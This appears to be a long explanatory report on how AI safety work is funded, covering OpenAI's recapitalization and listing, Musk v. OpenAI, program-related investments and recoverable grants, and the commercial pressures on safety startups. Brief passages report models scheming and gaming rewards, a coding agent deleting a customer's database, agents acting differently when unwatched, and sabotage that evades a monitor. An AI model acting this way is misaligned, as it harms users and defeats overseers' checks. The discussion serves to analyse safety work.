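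The attack on Hugging Face is more troubling. It began while OpenAI was testing its agents, so blocking a release would have been too late to prevent it. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models and require changes, but it evidently didn't secure the necessary ones in time. Afterwards OpenAI asked California's governor for stricter rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics replied that OpenAI's own reforms were still voluntary. In July 2026 the critics Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of the company (Bracy).

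### The public listing

OpenAI will probably be the first US charity to take a company it controls public, but the expected date has slipped. In May 2026, Murray and Andhov expected a listing at the end of the year, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff it would happen in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November, Brockman expected OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

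At the start of December, OpenAI's IPO was expected in the first half of 2027, and the company was struggling to complete a private funding round. It had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but after a weak response from investors it cut its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised about $11 billion by then, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

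The Foundation's stake has already fallen from 26% to about 22.5% as the company has issued shares, though this doesn't reduce its Class N rights. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth about $281 billion, more than twice its value in October 2025. The Foundation could then keep its $25 billion promise by selling less than a tenth of its shares, which is much easier once a company is listed.

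But a listing could make those rights harder to use. Suppose the Safety and Security Committee delays an important model for three months and the share price drops by 15 percent. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, shareholders would lose about $188 billion on paper, including $42 billion that the Foundation had planned to give away. The directors would be legally free to accept that loss for safety, but they would have to explain it to pension funds as well as to a few large investors. Aguilar and Bracy want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI spells out such risks. Investors who know before they buy that a charity can override their interests may complain less if it does.

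### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping them. A charitable trust can arise without a formal trust document if a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Musk argued that his donations had created such a trust and that OpenAI broke it by becoming a business. He sought up to $150 billion for charity, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to the for-profit structure.

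OpenAI answered that Musk's donations had no conditions and that nobody had promised the organization would always be a nonprofit. Its lawyers also told the jury that Musk had once proposed a for-profit company, provided he controlled it. They portrayed the case as an attempt to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he started in 2023.

The jury never had to choose between these accounts. Musk had three years to sue, and OpenAI argued that any harm took place before 2021, as The American Bazaar reported. The jurors therefore first had to decide whether he had sued too late. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, all nine found that he had (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On the verdict form, they answered only questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion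 OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*).

The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it. She adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said the evidence was strong enough that she could have dismissed them "on the spot".

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said there was no doubt that the two men had enriched themselves, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He had lost on that question of timing. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline depended on facts, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person would have noticed that OpenAI had changed. Even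 if Musk won on that point, he would probably need a new trial to resolve the question about the trust.

No court has decided whether OpenAI's early donations came with an enforceable promise, or whether its leaders broke one. Murray and Andhov see Musk's lawsuit as a warning against relying on private individuals to police nonprofits. The ruling against Musk doesn't decide what attorneys general may do, and California's agreement with OpenAI doesn't affect anyone's rights in other cases.

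### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit controlled the company and had a claim on its future profits, both of which were valuable. Transformer found in 2024 that even experts couldn't tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, partly because outsiders didn't know exactly what it owned.

OpenAI's tax return listed no "controlled entities", which the nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui took to mean that the nonprofit was entitled to at most half of the company's future profits. Half of the company's $157 billion valuation was $78.5 billion, but reports at the time put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $37.5 billion, or 24 percent. It ended up with 26 percent a year later. The long negotiation barely increased its share, and the larger gain was that it no longer had to give up control.

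Whether 26 percent was enough depends mainly on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table assumes that the caps for all investors and staff totaled $1 trillion, an invented figure, and that the nonprofit received everything above that. It ignores later dilution and the Foundation's right to extra shares.

| Total profit for all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26 percent |
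|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the Foundation gains from the exchange if total profits stay below about $1.35 trillion and loses if they go higher. If the only possible outcomes were $500 billion and $10 trillion, the old structure would be worth more on average once the chance of the larger one reached about 2 percent. Someone who expects OpenAI to become an ordinary technology giant should therefore be fairly happy with the exchange, while someone who believes OpenAI's own predictions about AGI should think the nonprofit sold too cheaply. The Foundation's right to extra shares, which pays out only after enormous growth, would offset part of the loss if profits are that high.

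OpenAI can reply that a claim on profits above such high caps had never produced any money. At the $500 billion valuation, Microsoft's 27 percent was worth $135 billion, about ten times what it had invested and far short of a hundredfold return. The Foundation traded a remote chance of profit for shares it can sell, and it can start spending on AI risks before AGI arrives, when the money may do the most good.

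The nonprofit's control of OpenAI is harder to price. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who has advised another AI company on fundraising, told Transformer that removing that control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, the expert on health conversions, thought the law required the buyers to pay for control. Karen Blackistone, a lawyer at an investment firm, saw no duty to pay for it separately. OpenAI avoided most of this dispute by leaving the nonprofit in charge of appointments. But the 2019 agreements put the mission before profit in every decision, and the mission now has absolute priority only on safety and security. No published figure shows what the nonprofit received for that concession.

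The only large outside offer came in February 2025, when Musk and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest. OpenAI's board refused. Eight months later, the nonprofit received shares worth $130 billion and kept control, a better result than accepting the bid. However, a bid from a competitor who was suing the company is a poor guide to a fair price, and OpenAI's value rose sharply in those eight months.

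Chan Loui doubted in 2024 that the nonprofit's directors would bargain hard, because the people who had tried to restrain Altman were gone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California partly made up for this. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, though the state's published conditions don't include a valuation. California agreed not to object, on the basis that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. It relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers, and if that information left out anything material, the agreement no longer holds and California could still challenge the price.

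## Program-related investments, recoverable grants and other money between gift and investment

OpenAI raised most of its capital from investors who wanted a profit, and its nonprofit then had to bargain with them over control. A smaller company can sometimes raise part of its money from charitable funders, on terms between a gift and an ordinary investment. The funder may buy shares and keep any gains for charity, or give money that the company repays only if it does well. The best-defined such arrangement in US law is the program-related investment, or PRI, a loan or share purchase that a private foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose.

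### Why foundations need an exception to take risks

Before 1969, a US charity that invested recklessly could lose its tax exemption. Congress decided this was too harsh and taxed private foundations on risky investments instead. Under section 4944 of the tax code, a foundation owes 10 percent of any investment that jeopardizes its charitable purposes for each year it holds the investment. If it doesn't get rid of the investment in time, it owes another 25 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations*. A $1 million investment held for three years could therefore cost the foundation $550,000 in tax, and managers who knowingly made such an investment can owe tax as well.

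The IRS judges a foundation's investment by whether its managers used ordinary business care and prudence in providing for the foundation's financial needs, according to its *IRC Section 4944(c)*. It looks at what they knew when they invested, so a later loss doesn't show that they were careless. A foundation with billions of dollars can probably put $1 million into a risky startup without needing any exception, but one with $5 million would have a much weaker case.

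PRIs are exempt from this tax if they meet three conditions:

- The primary purpose is charitable, which includes scientific and educational purposes. The investment must significantly further the foundation's charitable work, and the foundation wouldn't have made it otherwise.
- Making money is not a significant purpose. It counts against the foundation if people investing only for profit would probably have accepted the same terms.
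- Lobbying and election campaigns are not a purpose.

The second condition limits what the foundation may aim for, so an investment that happens to make a lot of money can still qualify. In an example the US Treasury added in 2016, a foundation buys shares in a recycling company on the same terms as commercial investors, and the shares might pay a high return. The purchase still counts as a PRI because the company couldn't raise enough from those investors to get started. In an older example, a foundation buys shares and spends the dividends on charity. That purchase doesn't count because the company's own work does nothing for the foundation's purpose.

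In another of the 2016 examples, which is closer to AI safety, a foundation buys shares in a drug company that agrees to develop a vaccine for a disease of poor countries, sell it there at a price poor people can afford, and publish its research promptly. The company may charge other customers the market price. A foundation could make a similar agreement with a company that develops a test for deceptive AI models. That company might have to publish its methods and offer the test cheaply to academics and government testers, but could charge AI companies the full price.

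The exception would be harder to apply to a company like Apollo. Investors offered Apollo more than it wanted to take in its seed round, so a foundation buying on the same terms would struggle to show that profit-seeking investors would have refused those terms. The exception fits best when a company has a useful product but too few paying customers to interest a venture firm.

### What happens when the money comes back

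A private foundation has to pay out roughly 5 percent of its investments each year for charitable purposes. Program-related investments (PRIs) count towards this payout, and when a company repays the money, the foundation has to pay out that much more that year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Recycling charitable dollars* (2013). If the company never repays, the foundation treats the PRI as a grant.

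Suppose a foundation with $100 million pays out only the required $5 million a year. In the first year it makes a $1 million PRI and $4 million in grants. Three years later the company repays the $1 million, and the foundation has to give $6 million that year. Its grants total the same as if it had never made the PRI, but $1 million of them comes three years later, and the company has the use of that money in the meantime. So for a foundation that gives only the minimum, the benefit of recycling is the help to the company, plus any profit.

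That profit can be large if the PRI was in shares. The foundation has to distribute only the original sum again right away. It can add the profit to its endowment, where the usual yearly payout applies.

A foundation generally can't count a payment towards its payout if it or its insiders control the recipient, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the regulation, *§ 53.4942(a)-3*. Control includes the power to block the recipient's spending. A rich founder therefore can't meet a family foundation's payout by having it invest in the founder's own company.

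PRIs are also exempt from the rule that limits a private foundation to 20 percent of a company's voting stock. This could help a nonprofit that has become a private foundation and wants to keep a larger stake for charitable reasons.

A foundation that makes a program-related investment in a company has to supervise how the company spends the money, and it may want a lawyer's opinion that the investment qualifies. It can also ask the IRS for a ruling in advance, which is slow and expensive. If the legal work cost $40,000, it would add 4 percent to the cost of a $1 million investment and 40 percent to the cost of a $100,000 one. Many AI safety startups are looking for an amount closer to $100,000.

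Foundations have mostly used PRIs for safer things than startups, such as low-interest loans to charities building schools. A 2007 study cited by the Journal of Accountancy found that only about 4 percent of PRI loans defaulted. That rate is a poor guide to how shares in young AI companies will perform, since most of those companies will probably fail.

### Endowments, public charities and donor-advised funds

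PRIs to AI safety companies are hard to find, even among the field's better-known funders and companies. Foundations list their PRIs in their tax returns, so some may appear there that nobody has publicized.

The prominent deal closest to a program-related investment (PRI) was an ordinary investment. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought $7.5 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI*. They hoped to influence Anthropic, especially on how AI affects workers, but they paid from their standard investment pools and got no special agreement with the company. A couple of other foundations dropped out, asking, "What do they need our money for?" Anyone justifying the purchase as a PRI would have had to answer the same question, since Amazon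 had already invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

Section 4944 applies to private foundations, not to public charities such as Manifund. A public charity can buy shares in a startup without meeting the three-part test, but it must still serve its charitable purpose and avoid enriching private individuals more than incidentally.

Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. They get the tax deduction when they put money in and recommend later where it should go. Most of these funds support only established charities, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, so Manifund offers to take the donation and make the investment itself. If the investment pays off, the proceeds return to the donor's balance at Manifund, and the donor can direct them to something else.

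This largely removes the tax disadvantage that Carol N and Austin calculated for companies, because the donor gets the deduction and the company can receive the whole donation, less any fee. But the money can never come back to the donor personally. A donor who wants to profit personally from the shares has to buy them with taxed income.

### Recoverable grants

A recoverable grant starts as a gift, and the recipient returns some or all of it if the project goes well. The term has no legal definition, according to the law firm McDermott's *Innovative Finance Focus* (2021), so the conditions depend on the grant agreement.

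A recoverable grant agreement needs to state what triggers repayment, such as a sales target, a large funding round or the sale of the company. It also needs to limit repayment, normally to the original amount, because a grant that could return three times that amount would be much more like an investment. If the recipient fails before reaching the trigger, it owes nothing, and the funder has made an ordinary grant.

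The wording matters because a grant that the recipient must repay may legally be a loan, and a private foundation would then have to show that the loan qualifies as a PRI. McDermott advises funders not even to call such a grant "repayable". To avoid the problem, the agreement can have a successful recipient spend the sum on a new charitable activity or pass it to another organization, so that nothing returns to the funder. But the less the agreement resembles a debt, the less the funder can do if a successful company keeps the money. The funder can pay in instalments and withhold later ones, but once it has paid them all, it has to rely on the founders' wish to keep a good reputation among funders.

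Recoverable grants are also awkward to account for. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies explains that a funder can take back an ordinary conditional grant if the recipient misses a target. With a recoverable grant, the recipient returns the money after hitting the target. A company that expects to succeed may therefore need to record the grant as a debt, which could deter later investors, while one that expects to struggle may be able to record it as income.

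With a forgivable loan, the recipient owes the money from the start, and the lender cancels the debt if the recipient does enough good. This is often a better incentive for a safety group than a recoverable grant, which in effect charges the recipient for succeeding. But a group that does poor work would have to repay the loan, and it is probably also short of money.

### Five ventures with $1 million each

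Suppose a foundation has $5 million for five AI safety companies. It can give each company $1 million outright. It can make recoverable grants, where each company repays up to $1 million once its annual revenue passes $2 million or somebody buys it. Or it can make PRIs and take 10 percent of each company. Suppose also that each later funding round sells 20 percent of the company to new investors, and that all shares have equal rights.

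| Company | What happens | Returned from a gift | Returned from a recoverable grant | Returned from shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Second | Fails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Third | Reaches $3 million a year in revenue and stays there | $0 | $1 million, over five years | $0, because nobody wants to buy the shares |
| Fourth | Sells for $20 million after one more round | $0 | $1 million | $1.6 million |
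| Fifth | Sells for $500 million after two more rounds | $0 | $1 million | $32 million |
| Total | | $0 | $3 million | $33.6 million |

Nearly all the money from the shares comes from the fifth company. If it failed too, the shares would return $1.6 million and the recoverable grants $2 million. The shares return more than the grants on average if the fifth company has more than about a 1.3 percent chance of its large sale and otherwise fails. A foundation that makes only five investments would still usually lose money on the shares, unless it is unusually good at picking companies.

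For the founders, the only drawback of a gift is losing some freedom in how they spend the money. A recoverable grant is hardest on the third company, which has to find $200,000 a year, roughly the cost of an engineer, from a budget that isn't growing. The repayment would make little difference to the fifth company. If the funder takes shares, the third company pays nothing but has a part-owner indefinitely, and the fifth company's other owners give up $32 million.

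One likely outcome for a group that sells safety tests to a few AI companies is a steady, useful business that never becomes large. Shares in it would return nothing to the foundation unless it paid dividends, and repaying a recoverable grant would drain its cash. A gift may suit such a company best, even though the foundation would get no money back to use again.

### Gifts to companies from Jaan Tallinn

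The Survival and Flourishing Fund regularly recommends grants to companies but doesn't pay them itself. According to the fund, the payer is Survival and Flourishing Corp, a PBC whose main client is Jaan Tallinn. The grants are non-dilutive, meaning that the giver receives no shares. Because the money is Tallinn's and the payer is a company, the special rules for private foundations don't apply.

In 2026 the fund expected to distribute a total of $20 million to $40 million to charities and companies across all its rounds. A company must already be incorporated and have its own bank account. It normally has to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia, and companies elsewhere may have to accept stricter terms. The fund decides case by case whether to recommend a gift or an investment.

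To be sure of consideration, an applicant first needs a smaller, faster award called a speculation grant. Over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, but that doesn't show how many applicants tried to get one and failed. A full round takes six to eight months, and background checks on a company can add one to three more.

The model award letter for companies is short. The company agrees to spend the money only on the stated purpose unless it gets written consent to do otherwise. It also agrees to provide the reports specified in the letter, to protect Tallinn and the paying company from legal claims arising from its business, and not to transfer the grant. The letter doesn't require repayment, even if the founders sell the company for a large sum a year later. The fund generally doesn't track what recipients do afterwards.

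However, the fund's 2026 rules also require recipients, by default, to release all intellectual property for anyone to use, with software under permissive licences (Survival and Flourishing Fund). This makes it much harder for founders to turn a gift into private wealth, but a company whose main asset is its code could lose more by giving the code away than by selling 10 percent of its shares. The fund allows exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose, such as designs for components that reveal tampering. TamperSec, a company the fund has supported, is an obvious candidate for that exception because it makes a protective box for AI hardware that deletes a secret key if someone tampers with it.

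Restrictions on spending also make money less useful to a company. Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company from which Manifund grew, has taken both grants and investments. In Manifold Markets' *Why 501c3 grants might be bad*, a founder recalls that the company left a $200,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund mostly unspent because it wasn't sure how the fund wanted it spent. A $500,000 grant for charity prediction markets needed several rounds with lawyers, and the first experiment it paid for raised only $8,000, while $1 million from investors arrived by bank transfer. The founder guessed that restricted grant money was less than half as useful as cash, which would cancel out the tax advantage of giving. This is one person's impression of one company, but it is what one would expect from a startup whose plans change every few months.

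### Donated money that buys shares

Manifund prefers to fund companies through investments or loans rather than grants, especially above $100,000, because it thinks this encourages careful spending. Its main examples come from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a pooled charitable fund that JueYan Zhang manages. AISTOF has raised more than $30 million, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Through Manifund, Zhang arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to the software research lab Ink & Switch.

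Equistamp supplies engineers to groups such as METR and Redwood Research. It wanted the money to cover the gap between doing the work and getting paid, according to its *Operating capital for AI safety evaluation infrastructure*. One commenter objected that a profitable company should go to a bank and asked, "Is this really what grants are for?" In what seems to be the same discussion, another critic partly withdrew a complaint about a "disguised loan" after learning that the company couldn't get ordinary finance because of a co-founder's nationality. The first objection would be fair if a bank had been willing to lend. If none was, charitable money was providing finance that Equistamp couldn't get from a bank, and the company was giving up shares in return.

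Both investments used a SAFE, a contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells them at a fixed price. A SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date, according to Goez in *Evaluating a Post-Money SAFE for Your B2B AI Startup*. The investor's percentage stake in the company is roughly the payment divided by an agreed cap on the company's value.

Seldon Lab, the accelerator that Luthien joined, is itself a PBC, so the $350,000 bought a claim on the accelerator. Seldon planned to use the money to run its early 2026 programme and to invest in the 5 to 10 teams taking part. Split evenly among the teams, the full sum would have come to $35,000 to $70,000 each. *Build the Future of AI Safety*, an undated page that appears to be an early Seldon advertisement, offers each company $500,000 to $1 million "at standard terms", so even the smallest investment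 it describes is larger than the whole $350,000. Seldon also had money from private investors and a $53,000 gift from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The companies in Seldon's first batch later raised more than $10 million, according to Seldon Labs. When a commenter asked how much of this was due to Seldon, its co-founder Esben Kran claimed responsibility for at least $565,000 of direct investment. He also said Seldon had helped the companies become PBCs and had kept out a predatory investor. The $565,000 is his own estimate, but it is more informative about Seldon's contribution than the $10 million. Seldon says one of the most likely ways for the programme to fail is for its companies to drift away from safety-critical problems.

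Surplus, the incubator that Manifund launched with the San Francisco workspace Mox in June 2026, publishes clearer terms. It invests $100,000 through a SAFE with a $2 million cap, which gives it about 5 percent of the company, or more if the next investors value the company below $2 million. By July it had raised $1.5 million for its first batch. Manifund's *Surplus for massive public good* says that a founder committed to running a nonprofit might get a grant instead, "but we'll try to argue you out of this". One reader pointed out that about half of the projects Surplus lists as inspiration are nonprofits or close to it. A free course or a website explaining AI risk can be very useful without an obvious customer.

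Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator in London, lets founders choose whether to form a nonprofit or a company. It offered participants a stipend on request and runs separate networks for donors and investors. Of the 11 organizations in its winter 2024/25 programme, at least three were companies, several were nonprofits, and others hadn't decided (Catalyze Impact). One public benefit corporation was seeking $400,000 in either donations or investments. Luthien took part as a nonprofit with a seed grant from AISTOF and became a company about a year later.

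### Money that waits for a decision

Because of cases like Luthien's, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, suggests that funders pay a team to spend six months finding out whether its research could become a product. The money would become a donation if the team then starts a nonprofit, or shares if it starts a PBC. He thinks a few existing programmes, including Seldon and Catalyze, come close to this.

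A team might receive $150,000 on the understanding that it will convert into 5 percent of any company the team starts. The team and funder agree on the price before anyone knows how valuable the company will be, so the team doesn't have to negotiate with each funder later, as Luthien had to. The team can also explore with an open mind, because it hasn't promised investors a product or donors a free tool.

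Founders who choose a nonprofit keep the $150,000 as a gift, while founders who choose a company give up 5 percent of their shares for it. A team could therefore avoid giving up shares by registering as a nonprofit, waiting until the money has become a donation, and turning into a company a year later. To prevent this, the agreement would need to cover later conversions too, perhaps for five years. A charity making such a payment would also have to make sure that both a grant and an investment served its purpose, because it wouldn't know at the start which one it was making.

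### Whether the pool really grows

Supporters of these arrangements hope one successful company could pay for many later projects. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. Coefficient Giving later gave it $3.5 million, and in 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into the much larger Resolution. Manifund argues that if Timaeus had been a startup, its early backers would have made extraordinary returns and could have funded other groups.

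But Timaeus grew on donations, so those returns would have had to come from other donors. Any money Coefficient paid to early backers would have left less for research. This might still be worthwhile if the early backers are better than Coefficient at finding new groups, because it would give them more money, but it wouldn't increase the total. Charitable money for AI safety grows only when somebody outside it pays, such as a business buying software or a company buying the whole startup.

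The same problem affects Austin Chen's idea of rewarding early investors through prizes from large funders. *What happened to impact markets*, an essay from Manifund, suggests that large funders could also reward them by buying shares at a higher price. According to the essay, Manifund's small experiments with similar ideas weren't worth the complication, and nobody signed up when its author proposed a conference session on the subject.

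### Private gains and conflicted funders

A gift to a company also enriches its owners. If two founders own 80 percent of a company and a funder gives it $1 million, their shares may be worth up to $800,000 more on paper until the company spends the money. Tallinn can do this with his own money. A charity must be able to show that the founders' gain is incidental to the public benefit, which is easier if the company publishes its results or has to spend the money on work that customers wouldn't pay for.

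Taking shares in a company gives charity part of any gain in its value, but also gives the funder a reason to want the company to look good. Manifund advises founders to consider becoming companies, publishes information about which groups need money, and runs an incubator, Surplus, that takes a stake of about 5 percent in each company. Manifund's advice may well be sincere, and it was arguing for shares before Surplus existed, but the incubator's stake is relevant to founders weighing that advice.

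The field is also small enough for the same people to be involved in both investments and grants. Zhang's fund, AISTOF, has a stake in Seldon, and he also approves speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Seldon its $53,000. There is no sign that he was involved in that gift, and any profit on AISTOF's stake goes to a charitable account, not to him. But a fund manager whose early investments do well will find it easier to attract donors, so some conflict of interest remains.

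Funders can reduce the problem by publishing their holdings and keeping people out of decisions about companies in which their own fund has shares. Coefficient's policy of giving away its AI shares goes further. Charity still benefits if those shares rise in value, but the funder that took the risk no longer decides how to spend the gains.

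## How the need to sell changes what safety companies work on

Funders who own shares may want a company to look good, but paying customers have more influence over what its staff do each week. Even if a research group builds a product only to pay for its research, the product needs engineers, salespeople and support staff. Investors judge the company largely by its sales, so the next funding round comes to depend on the product. When there aren't enough people or computers for everything, managers can see what they would lose by neglecting a customer much more easily than what they would lose by postponing an experiment that no customer asked for.

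Marius Hobbhahn described this path two years before Apollo became a company, in a comment on Eric Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023). He imagined founders who start a product purely to subsidize safety research, then move more of their talent to the product because the company's survival depends on it. He wrote that investors, status and growth pull people towards profit, and that these forces are much more tangible than those pulling them towards safety.

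For example, suppose a company has 12 researchers and 8 product staff. Sales are behind schedule a year before it needs to raise money, so it moves 4 researchers to the product. The company then raises the money and hires 15 product staff and 5 researchers. Research has fallen from 60 percent of the staff to about 33 percent, but the company now has 13 researchers, one more than it started with, so it can truthfully say it does more research than ever. Whether safety has lost anything depends on how much of their time the 13 researchers spend on safety, because the 27 product staff also need their help.

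Hobbhahn also imagined a group that sets out to test the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. Only a few companies build such models, while many businesses use weaker ones and would pay for tests of their own applications. Most of the group's work could therefore shift to testing those applications, even if everyone in the group still cares about dangerous models.

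He worried that each of these decisions would be easy to justify at the time and hard to reverse later. Some investors will have joined only for the product, and some staff will only want to build things that customers use. A company that wanted to return to research would have to persuade or replace these people.

One reader replied that this only shows people could do better alignment work if they didn't have to worry about profits, which doesn't help anyone who has no other source of money. This objection was stronger in 2023, because grants have grown so much since.

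### Hobbhahn's test

By January 2026 Hobbhahn thought that some safety products were worth building. He published *The case for AGI safety products* alongside Apollo's announcement that it was becoming a PBC, so he had an interest in the conclusion, though he also lists many ways he could be wrong. His test is whether customers create incentives close enough to those of someone trying to reduce extreme risks. If they do, selling a product gives researchers faster and better feedback. Otherwise, he calls safety products "an actively bad idea", because they pull people towards less useful work.

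He thinks the incentives have moved closer together since late 2024, when researchers began to see mild versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that scheme or knowingly game their rewards. Ordinary customers sometimes run into these failures too. For instance, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. Businesses may therefore pay for protection against problems that at least resemble the one he cares about.

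The resemblance helps only if what a company learns from its customers carries over to the cases that matter most. Hobbhahn divides this into two kinds of transfer:

- **From today's systems to later ones.** He expects the first AI that can do safety research by itself, on projects that would take an expert six months or more, to be a scaled-up version of current models. Tools for running tests or watching agents should then need only modest changes. Even if future models reason in a way nobody can read, they will probably still write code and send commands that a monitor can check.
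- **From common problems to rare, severe ones.** Many businesses worry about leaks of private data, and very few worry about a model that plots against its developer. But one method may serve for both. A well-calibrated monitor can look for either, and access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also stop a misaligned model.

He is less confident about AI that far exceeds human ability. He also accepts that anyone who thinks safety mostly needs new theory should reject his argument, because they would learn little from selling tools for today's models.

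Whether a company does more for safety than a nonprofit can depend on transfer, or how much its product work also helps safety. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on research aimed directly at extreme risks and $8 million on its product, while a nonprofit spends $4 million, all on that research. If each dollar spent on the product does as much for safety as 50 cents of research, the company's work is worth $6 million of research, more than the nonprofit's. At 25 cents, the two are equal. At 10 cents, the company's work is worth only $2.8 million, despite its larger budget. If each product dollar instead does as much harm as 10 cents of research does good, the figure falls to $1.2 million.

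Nobody can measure these numbers, but some kinds of work clearly do better than others. Hobbhahn favours products for monitoring, evaluations, interpretability, computer security and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He thinks theory and most AI governance work belong in nonprofits. Other research might support a small consultancy but would never grow enough for investors. Monitoring is his best candidate, and Apollo now sells a monitoring product called Watcher, though he said in January that the idea had yet to be confirmed in practice.

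Even in promising areas, Hobbhahn expects companies to get "pulled sideways". AI companies that buy safety tests may pay more for tests of their models' capabilities or for environments to train them in. A safety monitor can also be used to improve an agent's performance. A group that starts by selling to AI companies may find too few of them and turn to businesses whose problems have little to do with extreme risks. In each case, someone can argue that the other work will fund more safety work later. Hobbhahn says this is sometimes true and that he worries about fooling himself.

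He also considers whether ordinary businesspeople would build these products anyway, leaving people who care about safety free to work on something else. He thinks they would start years too late, lack the expertise, and have little reason to prepare for a danger that no customer had faced yet. This argument is persuasive for a tool against scheming but much less so for a tool that stops data leaks, which security companies already have good reason to build.

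### Reliable AI is also more profitable AI

A reader who was considering building safety monitors asked what businesses would do without them. If businesses would otherwise hold back from using AI because it is unreliable, a monitor removes that obstacle and makes AI more profitable. The reader suggested asking whether a company that cared about safety only when it made money would build the same product.

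Apollo answered that monitors probably do make AI more useful to businesses, but are unlikely to advance the most capable models. Hundreds of people at AI companies already work full time on advancing those models, and Apollo thought the harm from other businesses writing code faster was very small. The reader replied that higher profits for AI's users still make developing new models more attractive. That is true, but AI companies were already spending enormous sums, so one monitoring company probably makes little difference to how much they spend.

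A more serious danger is that monitors catch only the failures customers notice. Suppose a monitor stops 95 percent of an agent's ordinary mistakes but only 10 percent of deliberate sabotage, and a business is so pleased that it runs five times as many agents. Ordinary mistakes that get through would fall to a quarter of their old level, while successful sabotage would rise to four and a half times its own. The customer would think the product was excellent, and the company selling it could discover the problem only by deliberately testing for sabotage, work that may lose out to customers' requests.

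AE Studio, the consultancy behind *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, welcomes the link between safety and profit. A system's "alignment tax" is the extra cost or lost performance that comes from making it safe. If a technique makes a system both safer and more useful, the tax is negative, and companies will adopt the technique out of self-interest. In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay, a writer from AE Studio argued that this would also draw money and skilled people into alignment.

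Selling safety works best for faults that buyers can see. A business will pay for an agent that stops deleting files. It has much less reason to pay for research into whether the agent would behave differently if it knew nobody was watching, because the agent may look perfect until it does. Fixing that problem probably still costs a company more than it earns.

AE Studio accepts that customers may reward methods that work only on current models. It thinks researchers can often detect when a method stops working on larger models, and that a documented failure would be more persuasive than a theoretical argument. It also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70 percent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with some chance of making AI more capable. But almost all alignment research has some chance of doing that, so the survey mainly shows that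 few researchers want a total ban.

Kat Woods, the careers adviser who recommends trying a nonprofit first, thinks direction matters more than speed, because a well-funded company can move fast and still do nothing for safety. She guesses that the typical safety nonprofit achieves nothing, while the typical safety company makes AI slightly more dangerous. Her main exception to the nonprofit-first advice is for people with expensive projects whom the few large funders have already turned down.

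Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion. Many successful startups change direction before they find something that sells, so the commenter would build whatever finds a market, then return to safety a year later with more money and a large team. Some founders might do this, but they would still have the investors and staff who joined for the other product, as Hobbhahn had warned. Trying a nonprofit first, as Woods advises, keeps the choice open for longer.

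### Conjecture: from research to campaigning

Conjecture is one of the earliest tests of whether venture capital can pay for alignment research. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started it in London around the beginning of 2022. They and most of their early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models and released them publicly. Conjecture raised $10 million from investors including the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX.

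Much of Conjecture's early research was on interpretability. In December 2022 its researchers published early results on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to label. But the company was already reconsidering its plans. Longterm Wiki's *Connor Leahy* lists a 2022 retrospective on the company's first eight months and, from 2023, *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*. *Cognitive Emulation* proposed building AI that reasons in limited, humanlike steps that people can follow, instead of ever more powerful models that nobody understands.

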